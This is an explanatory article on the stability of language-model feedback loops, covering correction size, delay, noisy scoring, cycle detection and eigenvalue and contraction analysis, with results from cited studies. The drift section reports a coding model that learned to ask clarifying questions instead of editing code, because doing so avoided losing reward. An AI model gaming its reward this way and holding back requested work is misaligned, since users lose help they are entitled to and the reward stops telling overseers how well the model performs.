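# The stability of language model feedback loops under delayed and noisy reward

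## What is fed back and what it means for a loop to settle

In a language model feedback loop, a person or a program scores a model's output, and the score helps determine the next output. Examples include a chatbot revising an essay until it meets a brief and a company retraining a model on its users' reactions. Engineers hope the output will improve with each pass. In some loops it improves and then stops changing, but in others it oscillates or drifts, and late or inaccurate scores can cause this in a loop that would otherwise settle. Much of the theory for predicting the outcome comes from control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots.

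### One loop, part by part

Suppose a model has to summarize an article in 100 words and writes 140. A program counts the words and reports that the summary is 40 words too long. The model revises, and the program counts again. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) tested a loop of this kind with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. With a target of 200 words, 26.8% of first drafts were close enough to pass, and 57.0% were after one revision.

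Each pass through generating, scoring and updating is a *round*. The *state* is whatever the loop carries from one round to the next, here the current draft. The *generator* turns the state into an output, the *scorer* judges that output, and the *update* produces the next state from the old state and the score. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, write the same scheme as three functions:

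y<sub>t</sub> = G(x<sub>t</sub>), e<sub>t</sub> = H(y<sub>t</sub>, ω<sub>t</sub>), x<sub>t+1</sub> = Φ(x<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t</sub>)

Here x is the state, y the output, e the feedback, and ω any outside information that the scorer uses, such as a test result or a user's reaction. In the summary loop the state and the output are the same text, so G leaves the state unchanged, H counts the words, and Φ revises the text.

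A loop's state includes any earlier drafts and reports that affect what the model writes next, and these are easy to overlook. Retkowski and Waibel gave the model only the source text, the latest summary and the target each time. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested 19 models on similar tasks and left all the earlier drafts and reports in the model's input. When they deleted that history from loops that had begun to repeat themselves, but kept the current draft and report, the models often continued differently.

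The *correction size*, k, is the fraction of the measured error that the loop tries to remove in one round. Control theory calls it the gain. If a summary is 40 words too long, a revision that cuts 20 words has k = 0.5, one that cuts 40 has k = 1, and one that cuts 60 has k = 1.5 and leaves the summary 20 words short. A language model may not make the full correction it is asked for, so k has to be measured. Jiang and colleagues measured it by holding a draft fixed and varying only the requested change. One model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had a median change of zero words for every request they tried between cutting 10 words and adding 20. A larger one sometimes cut too much when asked to shorten and added too little when asked to lengthen, so a single model can have several correction sizes.

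The *delay*, d, is the number of rounds between an output and the update that its score affects. A word count is normally available at once, so d = 0. Suppose instead that each count reaches the model one round late, and the model always adds or removes exactly the number of words reported. The summary's length runs 140, 140 (no count has arrived yet), 100, 60, 60, 100, and then the cycle repeats indefinitely. The length never settles, even though every count is correct, because each correction is based on the previous draft rather than the current one. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) describes an experiment with a deliberate delay of this sort, in which software suggested each model's next numerical answer based on that model's error some rounds earlier.

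Scores can also be wrong. *Scoring noise* is random error that averages to zero, as when a counter reads five words high on one draft and five low on the next. *Scoring bias* is error that does not average out. If the program always counts an eight-word title as part of the summary, the loop will settle at 92 words, and further rounds will not correct the error. Most scorers have a harder job than counting words. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026) lists known biases of language model judges towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing.

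### Where the state lives

The summary loop changes only a draft, so the draft is its state. In other loops, the state can be a prompt, a memory, a program, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer for prompts. In each round, the optimizer runs an existing prompt on a small batch of tasks and collects the scores, along with any useful text such as compiler errors. A language model reads these and rewrites the prompt. The new version joins the pool of candidates only if it scores better on the same batch. A file of lessons that an agent writes for itself works similarly, because it is also text that enters the model's input on later tasks.

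In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the state of the loop is code. The system consists of coding agents, each a language model plus a program that supplies its tools and working procedure. In each round, one agent reads the logs of its own test results, chooses a feature to add and edits its own program, and a coding benchmark scores the new version. Any earlier agent can become the parent of the next one, so the state is the whole archive of agents, not just the latest.

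*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that adjusts the weights of Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into scores, adjusts the weights, checks the result against a set of tests and releases the next version.

| State | Example | What the loop leaves unchanged | Time per round |
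|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Summary revision | Model and instructions | Seconds: one short generation and a word count |
| Prompt or memory | GEPA | Model weights | The time to run a small batch of tasks twice, plus a wider test if the prompt improves: minutes for short tasks |
| Code | Darwin Gödel Machine | Model weights, and the rule for choosing which agent to edit | About 8 hours: 80 rounds, two at a time, in about two weeks |
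| Weights | Composer | The reward rules, unless engineers change them | About 5 hours |

The length of a round matters because d counts rounds, not hours. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, well within a five-hour round. In a loop with five-minute rounds, an hour would be a delay of 12 rounds.

People call all of these systems self-improving, but in different senses. The summary loop changes only its own text and leaves the model unchanged. GEPA changes a model's behavior by changing its prompt, so restoring the old prompt undoes the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the tools it will use for the next edit, so a bad change can leave an agent unable to edit code (the system discards such agents). Cursor's training system, rather than Composer itself, updates Composer's weights.

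The term fits autoresearch least well. In this project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, keeps or discards the edit depending on the result, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent is tuning a different and much smaller model than the one it runs on. Autoresearch is still a feedback loop, with the training code as its state. Whether a loop settles depends on how its state responds to scores, not on whether that state is part of the model doing the work.

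### Fixed points, cycles, drift and stable ranges

A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged. A summary of exactly 100 words is a fixed point if the model stops editing when the reported error is zero. A *cycle* is a set of states that the loop visits repeatedly in the same order, like the six-round pattern that the delayed word count produced.

*Drift* is sustained movement in one direction without a return. For example, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that nothing in the reward counteracted this. The rate of edits would have kept falling steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

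A loop is *stable* if it returns to the same state, or the same range of states, after a small disturbance. A fixed point can be unstable. With k = 2.5, a 100-word summary stays at 100 words, but a 104-word summary becomes one of 94 words, then one of 109, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the one before.

A loop settles into a range of states because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a stable loop may never produce the same text twice. Wu and colleagues show that if each round shrinks the expected distance from some central state to a fraction ρ of what it was, and randomness adds at most σ, the average distance eventually falls to σ/(1 − ρ) or less. For example, if each round halves the distance and random wording adds up to four words, the loop will end up, on average, within eight words of the centre. If the model always picks the most probable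 next word, the randomness disappears and the loop can settle on one exact text.

"The same range" can also refer to meaning. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) measured how similar successive texts were in meaning and sorted loops into three types. Contractive loops stay in one cluster of meanings, oscillatory loops alternate among several, and exploratory loops have no stable cluster. Exploratory loops include aimless wandering as well as drift. Repeatedly asking a model to paraphrase its own output produced a contractive loop, and repeatedly asking it to negate its output produced an exploratory one. None of the experiments produced an oscillatory loop.

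### Settled and correct are different things

All of these definitions concern how a loop changes, not the quality of its output, so a loop can settle on a wrong answer.

Revision loops often settle into repeating drafts without meeting their target. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, models had up to eight revisions to reach an exact word count while keeping certain required words. After every draft, the scorer reported exactly how many words to add or remove and which required words were missing. Of the 5,272 attempts that failed, 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row, or 69.0% including those that ended in a cycle. Jiang and colleagues also let a sample of failed attempts continue to round 32, but only 12 of the 125 that still fitted in the model's input succeeded.

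The scorer was exact, so the failure came from the models, which had stopped responding to it. The correction size k had fallen to zero, and when k is zero every state is a fixed point, including the wrong ones. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports a milder effect in question answering, where models' gains levelled off within ten rounds even though the feedback drew on the true answer.

A biased scorer also makes a loop settle at the wrong value. The loop that stops at 92 words responds correctly to its feedback, but its scorer gives an error of zero at that length. Someone can find the mistake only by checking the output against a count that the loop does not use.

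### Reinforcement learning and the two meanings of "delayed reward"

Loops that change weights mostly do so by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model, which the field calls the *policy*, produces outputs. A scorer gives each one a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. A widely used algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Say it samples eight answers to a maths problem, and the two correct ones score 1 while the six wrong ones score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers stand 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The standard version divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

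A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean(r)) / std(r)

The algorithm then raises the probability of the words in answers with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A, with a limit on the size of each update. If all eight answers earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The learning rate, a number that scales every weight change, works much like the correction size in the summary loop.

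In reinforcement learning, "delayed reward" usually means a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. A coding agent may take fifty steps before anyone runs the tests, and then it gets one number for all fifty. This makes it hard to work out which steps deserved the credit. Basic GRPO doesn't separate them, and gives every word in an attempt the same A. Agrawal and colleagues note that training on such end-of-task scores typically takes tens of thousands of attempts, and they argue for GEPA because written feedback carries more information per attempt.

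In control theory, a delay means that the score arrives after the state has already changed, as with the late word count, so the loop may correct an error it has already fixed. An end-of-task reward need not cause this, because if the loop waits for the result before it changes anything, d is zero, even if the task took a day.

Feedback in real systems can be both late and hard to attribute to any single choice. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that chooses the settings for a computing system and then takes no further part. Its only feedback is the measured outcome of the whole run. Cursor expects Composer's feedback to become more like this as Composer takes on longer jobs and users check in only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect that feedback to be rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging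 a finished piece of work. It may also be out of date, because with a new version every five hours, feedback on a twelve-hour job would concern a model that Cursor had already replaced twice.

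## Recording a loop and telling convergence, cycles and drift apart

Convergence, cycles and drift can look alike over a few rounds. In the summary loop with late word counts, an observer who stopped after the fourth round would have seen the summary getting shorter and might have called it drift. Telling the patterns apart requires a complete record, more than one run, and comparisons between non-adjacent rounds.

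### What to record

A recording of a loop should include each round's state, output and score, and the round in which that score took effect. The state should include everything in the model's input, not just the latest draft. The recording should also include the settings: the model version, the instructions, any memory limit, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, kept the raw text of every round in one log and calculated all the measurements from it, so trying a new measure did not require rerunning the model.

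The next step is to run several copies of the loop from the same start with the same settings, so that only the model's random choices differ. If the copies settle in different places, the loop has several resting places, and a single run would have shown only one.

Kaplanski also uses two simple checks. The first generates the same number of outputs from the starting text alone, without feeding any back. If these resemble each other as much as the loop's outputs do, feedback is not the cause of the similarity. The second shuffles the order of the rounds and repeats the calculation. A cycle depends on order, so an apparent cycle that still appears after shuffling is not real.

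### Three comparisons

D(a, b) is the distance between texts a and b, with zero meaning they are identical. For each output y<sub>t</sub>, we calculate its distance from the previous output, D(y<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t−1</sub>), from the output two rounds back, D(y<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t−2</sub>), and from the first output, D(y<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>).

| Pattern | From the previous output | From two rounds back | From the first output |
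|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Falls to zero, or to a low level set by random wording | About the same as from the previous output | Levels off |
| Cycle of two | Stays large | Much smaller than from the previous output | Alternates between two levels |
| Drift | May be small, but does not die away | Larger than from the previous output | Keeps rising |
| Wandering | Stays large | About as large | High, with no trend |

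The two-back distance means little without the previous-output distance beside it, because a loop that has stopped altogether also matches its output of two rounds ago. Kaplanski therefore subtracts one average from the other:

period-2 score = mean D(y<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t−1</sub>) − mean D(y<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t−2</sub>)

A loop at rest scores about zero, and a cycle of two scores well above it.

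Detecting longer cycles requires comparing rounds that are further apart. In the late word-count loop, the length differs on average by 27 words from the previous round and by 53 from two rounds back, which is what drift would produce. The difference is zero only when each round is compared with the one six rounds back. Kaplanski therefore tries every gap up to half the length of the run and sees which gives the smallest distance. With this method, a cycle of six can be detected only in a run of at least 12 rounds.

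Distance from the first output is also an imperfect measure, because it can't rise any further once the texts are completely different. During a long drift it eventually levels off, even though the outputs are still changing. Comparing later outputs with one from the middle of the run will usually show the drift.

The scores should be recorded and analyzed in the same way as the texts. If a program's text has stopped changing but its score still goes up and down, the variation comes from the scorer or the test conditions.

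### Measuring how similar two texts are

Edit distance measures differences in wording by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, usually as a share of the length. To compare meaning, an embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists and equals 1 when the directions match. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) subtracts cosine similarity from 1 to measure how far each output is from the previous turn's output and from the first.

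Raw cosine values are hard to interpret because many embedding models give high similarities even to unrelated sentences. Tacheny rescales them using sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. On the new scale, 95% of the pairs that people considered very similar score above about 0.65. The rescaling keeps every pair in the same order, so it cannot fix a measure that ranks the pairs badly.

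Comparing outputs by wording can lead to a different diagnosis of a loop than comparing them by meaning, most clearly when the loop paraphrases. In Tacheny's contractive loop, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrote one sentence about music 50 times. Each version's semantic similarity to the one before was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75, so the loop converged in meaning.

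Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, used edit distance to identify two-round cycles in repeated paraphrasing. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. They measured similarity as one minus the average edit distance between outputs two rounds apart. It was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The loops were still changing the text each round. With an instruction that demanded more varied grammar, GPT-4o-mini's outputs differed by 0.33 from those two rounds earlier, whereas a direct paraphrase typically differed from its source by 0.68.

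The two findings are compatible, and Tacheny's published transcript contains both patterns. From round 3 to round 13, the wording alternates while the meaning hardly changes, with music bridging "cultural divides" in the odd-numbered versions and transcending "cultural boundaries" in the even-numbered ones. But the meaning is less stable than one would expect from the similarity scores. In the original sentence, music connects people across "cultures and generations", and in the last it connects them across "cultures and time zones".

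The cycle Wang and colleagues found persisted when they switched at random among four instructions, alternated among four models, or raised the temperature as high as they could without getting nonsense. Altering 5% of the text after every round weakened it, from 0.77 to 0.62 when they swapped words and from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms. They argue that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, so the previous text is always a good answer to the next request. The next section derives cycles of two from the correction size instead.

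In each round the model produced ten candidates and the loop kept the most probable, which probably makes the cycles look stronger than they would be in ordinary use. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. The translation result, 0.87, also needs careful interpretation, because a loop that translates into another language and back must alternate. Counting each translation and back-translation as one round removes this alternation.

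### A cycle that looked like wandering

Tacheny's exploratory loop used the same model, with a prompt to summarize a sentence and then negate its main idea. Each output's similarity to the previous one was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, its similarity to the first was mostly below 0.2, and the software found no clusters.

The transcript suggests a more regular pattern. From round 20 to round 50, every even-numbered output describes reality as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. The vocabulary changes slowly, from perception and truth towards chaos and order, but the meaning reverses every round. Tacheny didn't compare outputs two rounds apart, and the software could not have found the alternation because a loop that reverses its meaning every round never meets its definition of a cluster. It defines a cluster as a continuous stretch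 of rounds in which each output scores at least 0.8 against the one before, allowing for a couple of exceptions in a row.

Tacheny reports one run per instruction, from one starting sentence, so neither result says how often such a loop would behave this way.

### Texts that barely change while their quality does

Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn loops on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. After the first turn, each model's prompt contained only its last answer and a short instruction such as "make it better".

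In the ideas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 drifted when asked to make each idea more novel, while Llama came close to converging under the same instruction. Claude changed its text by 0.24 in the second turn and still by 0.21 in the twelfth, ending 0.73 from where it began. No single step was nearly that large, so the steps must have been adding up. Llama's changes shrank from 0.16 to 0.03, and it ended 0.38 from its starting point. One of Claude's runs began with swarms of sensors for mapping ocean currents and ended by describing the ocean as the universe's autobiography. A judge model lowered that run's feasibility score from 5 to 1 by the third turn.

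Embeddings missed important changes in both code and mathematics. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original number of lines, while its meaning, as measured by embeddings, changed little. The share of programs passing their tests often peaked on the first turn and fell to almost zero by the fourth. The models could no longer see the original problem, which may explain much of the drop. In mathematics, most models' text changed by less than 0.05 per turn as measured by embeddings, yet Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, as graded by a Gemini model that had the correct answers.

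In one mathematics problem, Claude had to find the smallest number at which a certain network becomes connected. It gave the correct answer, 14, in turns 3 to 6, then went back to the wrong answer, 15. Changing a digit has a negligible effect on almost any measure of textual similarity, so for tasks like this the log should include the final answer, the test results and the length, and each should be compared separately across rounds.

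### Programs and images

Code repeats itself exactly more often than prose does, so a loop that produces code can be tracked more simply, by counting how many different states it has visited. If the count stops rising, the loop is only revisiting earlier states. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, used this count on loops in which a model made one change at a time to a small program for controlling an agent on a grid. Each loop ran for 300 rounds and accepted every valid change. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the changes, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs.

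They counted both full programs and program structures. Replacing LEFT with RIGHT changes the program but not its structure, so counting programs alone would overstate the variety. In 87% of the loops, more than 93% of the changes led to a structure that the loop had already visited, often through short cycles or by leaving the structure unchanged. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with another random part, did not converge as strongly, so the small programming language cannot fully explain the convergence.

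The same tendency appears in loops that involve pictures. In work by Hintze and colleagues, cited by Gurkan and colleagues, a model draws a picture from a description, a model describes the picture, and the new description becomes the next request. Across 700 runs and seven temperature settings, the loops ended up at 12 dominant visual themes.

The paraphrase, program and image loops converged although nothing in them scored the outputs and kept the better ones, so the convergence came from the models. In a loop with a scorer, a series of similar candidates is therefore weak evidence that those candidates score higher than others would.

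### Twin runs and the effect of chance

Suppose an engineer changes a loop halfway through and it ends somewhere unexpected. To tell whether the change was responsible, the engineer needs to know how often the loop ends somewhere unexpected without the change.

Kaplanski studied loops in which GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 rounds, with each output added to the end. In each round, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the running text, then sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. Pairs of runs with the same starting text and no disturbance ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time.

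Kaplanski gives a 95% interval of 31.0% to 38.6% based on 600 ordered pairs, but these come from 50 starting texts with four runs each, so every pair is counted twice. With the 300 distinct pairs, the interval would be about 29% to 40%, and accounting for runs that share a starting text would widen it further. The rate also depends on the clusters, since finer ones would separate more twins. A different loop needs its own baseline. With only 20 pairs, a true rate of 35% could easily be measured as anything from 14% to 56%, while 100 pairs would narrow that range to 26% to 44%.

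### Being moved and staying moved

Kaplanski then inserted text in round 15. It came from late in other runs of the same loop, so it resembled what the model might have written. Sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and 400 tokens is about 300 words. Each row below covers 200 runs.

| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed twin | Excess over the twin baseline | Changed cluster at once and was in that same new cluster at the end |
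|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

On the first measure, about 40 tokens are enough to redirect half the runs. However, a third of the runs would have diverged from their twins anyway, so most of that is chance. The last column uses a stricter measure. After a 400-token insertion, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. By the end, 32 of those 69 were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved elsewhere.

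The 24 runs that went somewhere else count as a lasting effect if any departure from the original behavior is a problem. The total is then 56 of 200, or 28%. (Kaplanski's summary gives 36% for this measure, which does not match the counts.) If the aim was to steer the loop to a particular place, only the other 32 runs count. Undisturbed runs also change cluster, so either figure should be compared with the same count from undisturbed runs over the same rounds.

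The 16% figure also depends on the clustering and on how much text is measured. It fell to 10% with four clusters and rose to 39.5% with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically. Measuring only the latest output gave 27%. A 4,000-character window taken straight after an insertion includes the inserted text, which accounts for some of the immediate jump. Waiting a few rounds before recording where the loop has gone avoids this.

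### What the loop keeps from one round to the next

An append loop adds each output to the existing text, while a replace loop, such as repeated paraphrasing, uses the output as the whole of the next state. In Kaplanski's replace loops, insertions of 80 or 200 tokens replaced the entire state, so each run in effect started again from a new text. The fact that 90% to 98% of these runs ended in a different cluster therefore doesn't show that the loops were easy to redirect.

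Kaplanski therefore showed the model the inserted text for one round while keeping the model's own output as the state. The rate in replace loops fell to between 12% and 32%. In the append loop it was 40% for 80 tokens and 36% for 200, compared with 54% and 70% when the inserted text stayed in the record. With 50 runs in each condition, 36% to 40% is indistinguishable from the 35% at which undisturbed twins separate. The inserted text therefore had little or no detectable lasting effect unless it stayed in the state.

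A longer memory can also lengthen the cycle. When Wang and colleagues showed the model its previous paraphrase as well as the current one, and asked for something different from both, the cycle of two became a cycle of three.

The effect of a memory limit is less certain. The append loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, so an insertion dropped out of the model's input within 10 to 15 rounds. When Kaplanski removed the limit, the share of runs that moved and stayed in the new cluster after 400 tokens rose from 16% to 29%. Kaplanski attributes the rise to the model still being able to see the insertion, which is plausible, but this comparison does not establish it. The share that moved immediately also doubled, from 35% to 68%, and the limit can hardly have caused that, because the text was only about 10,000 characters long at the time. Among the runs that moved, 46% stayed in the new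 cluster with the limit and 43% without it. If the clusters in the second experiment had finer boundaries, that alone could explain the difference.

Without the limit, inserting 1,500 tokens left 79% of runs outside their original cluster, but Kaplanski did not test insertions that large with the limit in place. If forgetting works as Kaplanski describes, a loop will lose a helpful correction as quickly as a harmful insertion.

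### Classifying a run

Most of these figures come from small or older models. Kaplanski's come mainly from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, and Tacheny's from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues included larger models, but those date from 2024. The newest model that Javaji and colleagues tested dates from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is recent but small. The methods carry over to current models, but the rates and thresholds may differ, so it is safer to measure them again for each loop.

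1. Decide what counts as the same output before looking at the results: the same text, meaning, program structure, final answer or test results. Use at least two of these.
2. Log every state, output, score and setting, and run at least 20 pairs of undisturbed copies for a rough baseline, or 100 if a difference of 10 points matters.
3. Set a minimum length. It should be at least twice the longest cycle worth detecting. If the loop has a memory limit, it should also be long enough to replace the whole memory twice. At about 600 characters per output, a 12,000-character memory takes 20 rounds to replace, so the minimum is 40.
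4. Ignore the opening rounds, then compare each output with the previous one, the one two rounds back and the first. Try every longer gap up to half the run.
5. Classify each measure separately. A loop can settle in meaning, alternate in wording and drift in length at the same time.
6. Read some of the outputs in order. Doing so would have exposed the alternation in Tacheny's negation loop.
7. To test stability, disturb some copies and leave their twins alone. Record where each copy is a few rounds after the disturbance and again at the end, and subtract the rate at which undisturbed twins separate.
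8. Double the length of a few runs and classify them again. Tacheny's paraphrase loop spent rounds 0 to 18 in one cluster and rounds 21 to 50 in another, at a medium setting of the cluster size. In Kaplanski's loops without a memory limit, 2,000 tokens seemed to have a less lasting effect than 1,500 after 30 rounds (32% against 51%), but 50 rounds later most of the gap had gone (46% against 53%). If the classification changes, the first run was too short. When to stop a loop that is doing useful work is a separate question, which depends on whether its output is still improving.

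## Calculating whether a loop settles when the score is prompt and exact

If every score is correct and arrives before the next update, the behavior of a simple loop depends on the correction size, k. Let x be the distance from the target. Each round removes k times that distance, so

x<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − k)·x<sub>t</sub>

After t rounds, the error is (1 − k)<sup>t</sup> times its starting value. The table shows the error for a summary that starts 16 words over its limit.

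| k | Error in successive rounds (words) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 16, 24, 36, 54, 81 | Growth in one direction |
| 0.5 | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Smooth convergence |
| 1 | 16, 0, 0, 0, 0 | On target after one round |
| 1.5 | 16, −8, 4, −2, 1 | Shrinking alternation |
| 2 | 16, −16, 16, −16, 16 | An endless cycle of two |
| 2.5 | 16, −24, 36, −54, 81 | Growing alternation |

The loop settles if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. (Late scores narrow this range.) A negative k means the model moves the wrong way, for example by adding words when it should cut them. The loop settles slowly when k is near either end of the range. With k = 0.5, the error falls below 1% of its starting value in seven rounds, while k = 0.1 and k = 1.9 both take 44 rounds.

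A loop with a good k can still settle off target. Suppose that each round the model halves the excess but also adds a five-word closing phrase. The summary then settles at 10 words over the limit, where the model cuts five words and adds five. In general, adding f words per round leaves a final error of f/k.

### Several errors at once

Correcting one fault in a draft can make another worse. Suppose a summary must include certain words. Let x be the number of words over the limit and y the number of required words still missing. Each round, the model halves the excess and restores half of the missing words, but each restored word needs a four-word phrase to hold it:

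x<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.5x<sub>t</sub> + 2y<sub>t</sub>

y<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.5y<sub>t</sub>

The coefficients form a matrix of local responses, J, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Each entry is the change in one error next round per unit of one error now. An eigenvalue of J is the factor by which J scales a mixture of errors whose proportions it leaves unchanged. The loop returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size. In one dimension, the only eigenvalue is 1 − k. Both eigenvalues of this J are 0.5, so the loop settles.

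*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) covers three cases for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, small errors shrink exponentially. If it is above 1, almost every state near the fixed point eventually moves away. If it is exactly 1, the linear test is inconclusive, and any convergence is slower than exponential. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports values of 0.24, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for the linear part of four trained models of this kind.

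The eigenvalues describe the long run, and the first few rounds can look quite different. Here is the summary loop starting at the right length with eight required words missing (fractions are averages over many runs):

| Round | Words over the limit | Required words missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
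| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

The total more than doubles in the first round and does not fall below its starting value until the fifth, so an engineer who tested only one round would reject a loop that works.

Wu and colleagues state in an appendix that the squared distance from the fixed point shrinks whenever the largest eigenvalue is below 1. This example is an exception, since the squared distance rises from 64 to 272. However, some weighted measure of error does shrink every round. If each missing word counts as much as eight excess words, the weighted error is 64, 48, 32, 20, 12, then 7, falling by at least a quarter each time.

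In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) found a similar gap between one step and many in real models. A language model normally picks one token and reads it back before choosing the next. Jones instead fed back the probability-weighted average of all the tokens' embeddings. The state could then change by arbitrarily small amounts, so Jones could calculate J exactly. The loop has no scorer, and each round is one token. Depending on the settings, it either fell into a repeating text or became chaotic, meaning tiny differences between two copies kept growing.

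Even where the smallest model settled into a repeating text, a typical step could multiply an error in the worst direction by about 13. The next step usually stretched that error much less, so multiplying the worst cases for each step greatly overstated the growth. Jones tried to use an upper limit on growth to tell chaos from repetition in 24 settings. Limits calculated over one, two or four steps at a time were right in 13 settings, and limits over 16 steps were right in 22.

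The eigenvalue test also works for cycles if J is replaced by the product of the matrices for each round. For one eight-token cycle, Jones calculated a largest eigenvalue of 0.0110, which implies that a disturbance shrinks to about 57% of its size per token. The rate measured in a separate implementation of the model was the same.

### Contraction, and what a local test leaves out

A loop is a *contraction* if one round brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. If F(a) is the state that follows a, then for some q below 1 and every pair of states a and b,

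D(F(a), F(b)) ≤ q·D(a, b)

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point, which the loop approaches from any starting state. There cannot be two, because one round would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were. Each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so after n rounds the distance to the fixed point is at most q<sup>n</sup>/(1 − q) times the length of the first step.

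Engineers can build this property into a network. In *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, Behzadian, Daley and colleagues trained a small network to solve Sudoku by editing its answer. The network judged each position by repeating one internal calculation, and they limited its weights so that q was 0.9. When they trained it with two repeats and then ran it with 16, its value estimates changed by 0.038, compared with 0.156 without the limit. It solved 90.7% of easy 4×4 puzzles, compared with 93.3% without the limit, a difference smaller than the spread across three training runs. The guarantee is loose because, after 16 repeats, it still allows an error 1.9 times as large as the first step. Behzadian and colleagues also stress that such a network can work without being a contraction.

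A proof of contraction has to cover the worst case, so its conditions can be much stricter than necessary. Jones proved that the token loop becomes a contraction at a high enough temperature. For the smallest model, the formula gives a temperature above 2,700, but Jones found no chaos above about 1.9 in sweeps that varied only the temperature.

The eigenvalue test is less demanding, but it only shows whether the loop is stable near one fixed point or cycle. At one setting, Jones's loop repeated "is it" when started from one state and wrote paragraph after paragraph beginning "The existence" when started from another. Both patterns were stable, so the test would pass on either one without revealing the other. In one map of 49,152 settings, two such families of text coexisted at about 20% of the settings.

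Tacheny calls a loop "contractive" if one run stays within one cluster of meanings, which is a weaker condition than contraction. Wu and colleagues suggest testing for contraction by revising several different first drafts and checking whether each pair grows closer.

Even a true contraction can have a wrong answer as its only fixed point. Wu and colleagues had a model revise its own fix for a software bug for ten rounds without seeing the tests used to score it. They chose two bugs on which the model settled on an incomplete fix. When the loop continued without new information, all five runs on each bug still passed the same share of the tests, 14.3% for one bug and 40% for the other. When the model was given a diagnosis of the cause, all five runs on the second bug passed all the tests.

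### The drift condition

The limit that Wu and colleagues place on a loop's average distance from its centre, despite random wording, follows from a *Lyapunov drift condition*. The condition applies to any measure of error V that is never negative, such as the words over the limit plus eight for each missing word. It requires that, from every state the loop can reach,

average of V<sub>t+1</sub> ≤ ρV<sub>t</sub> + s, with ρ at least 0 and below 1

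Here s is the most that randomness and other disturbances add per round. Applying the condition repeatedly gives these limits on the average error:

- After one round: ρV<sub>0</sub> + s
- After two rounds: ρ²V<sub>0</sub> + ρs + s
- After t rounds: ρ<sup>t</sup>V<sub>0</sub> + s(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ<sup>t−1</sup>)

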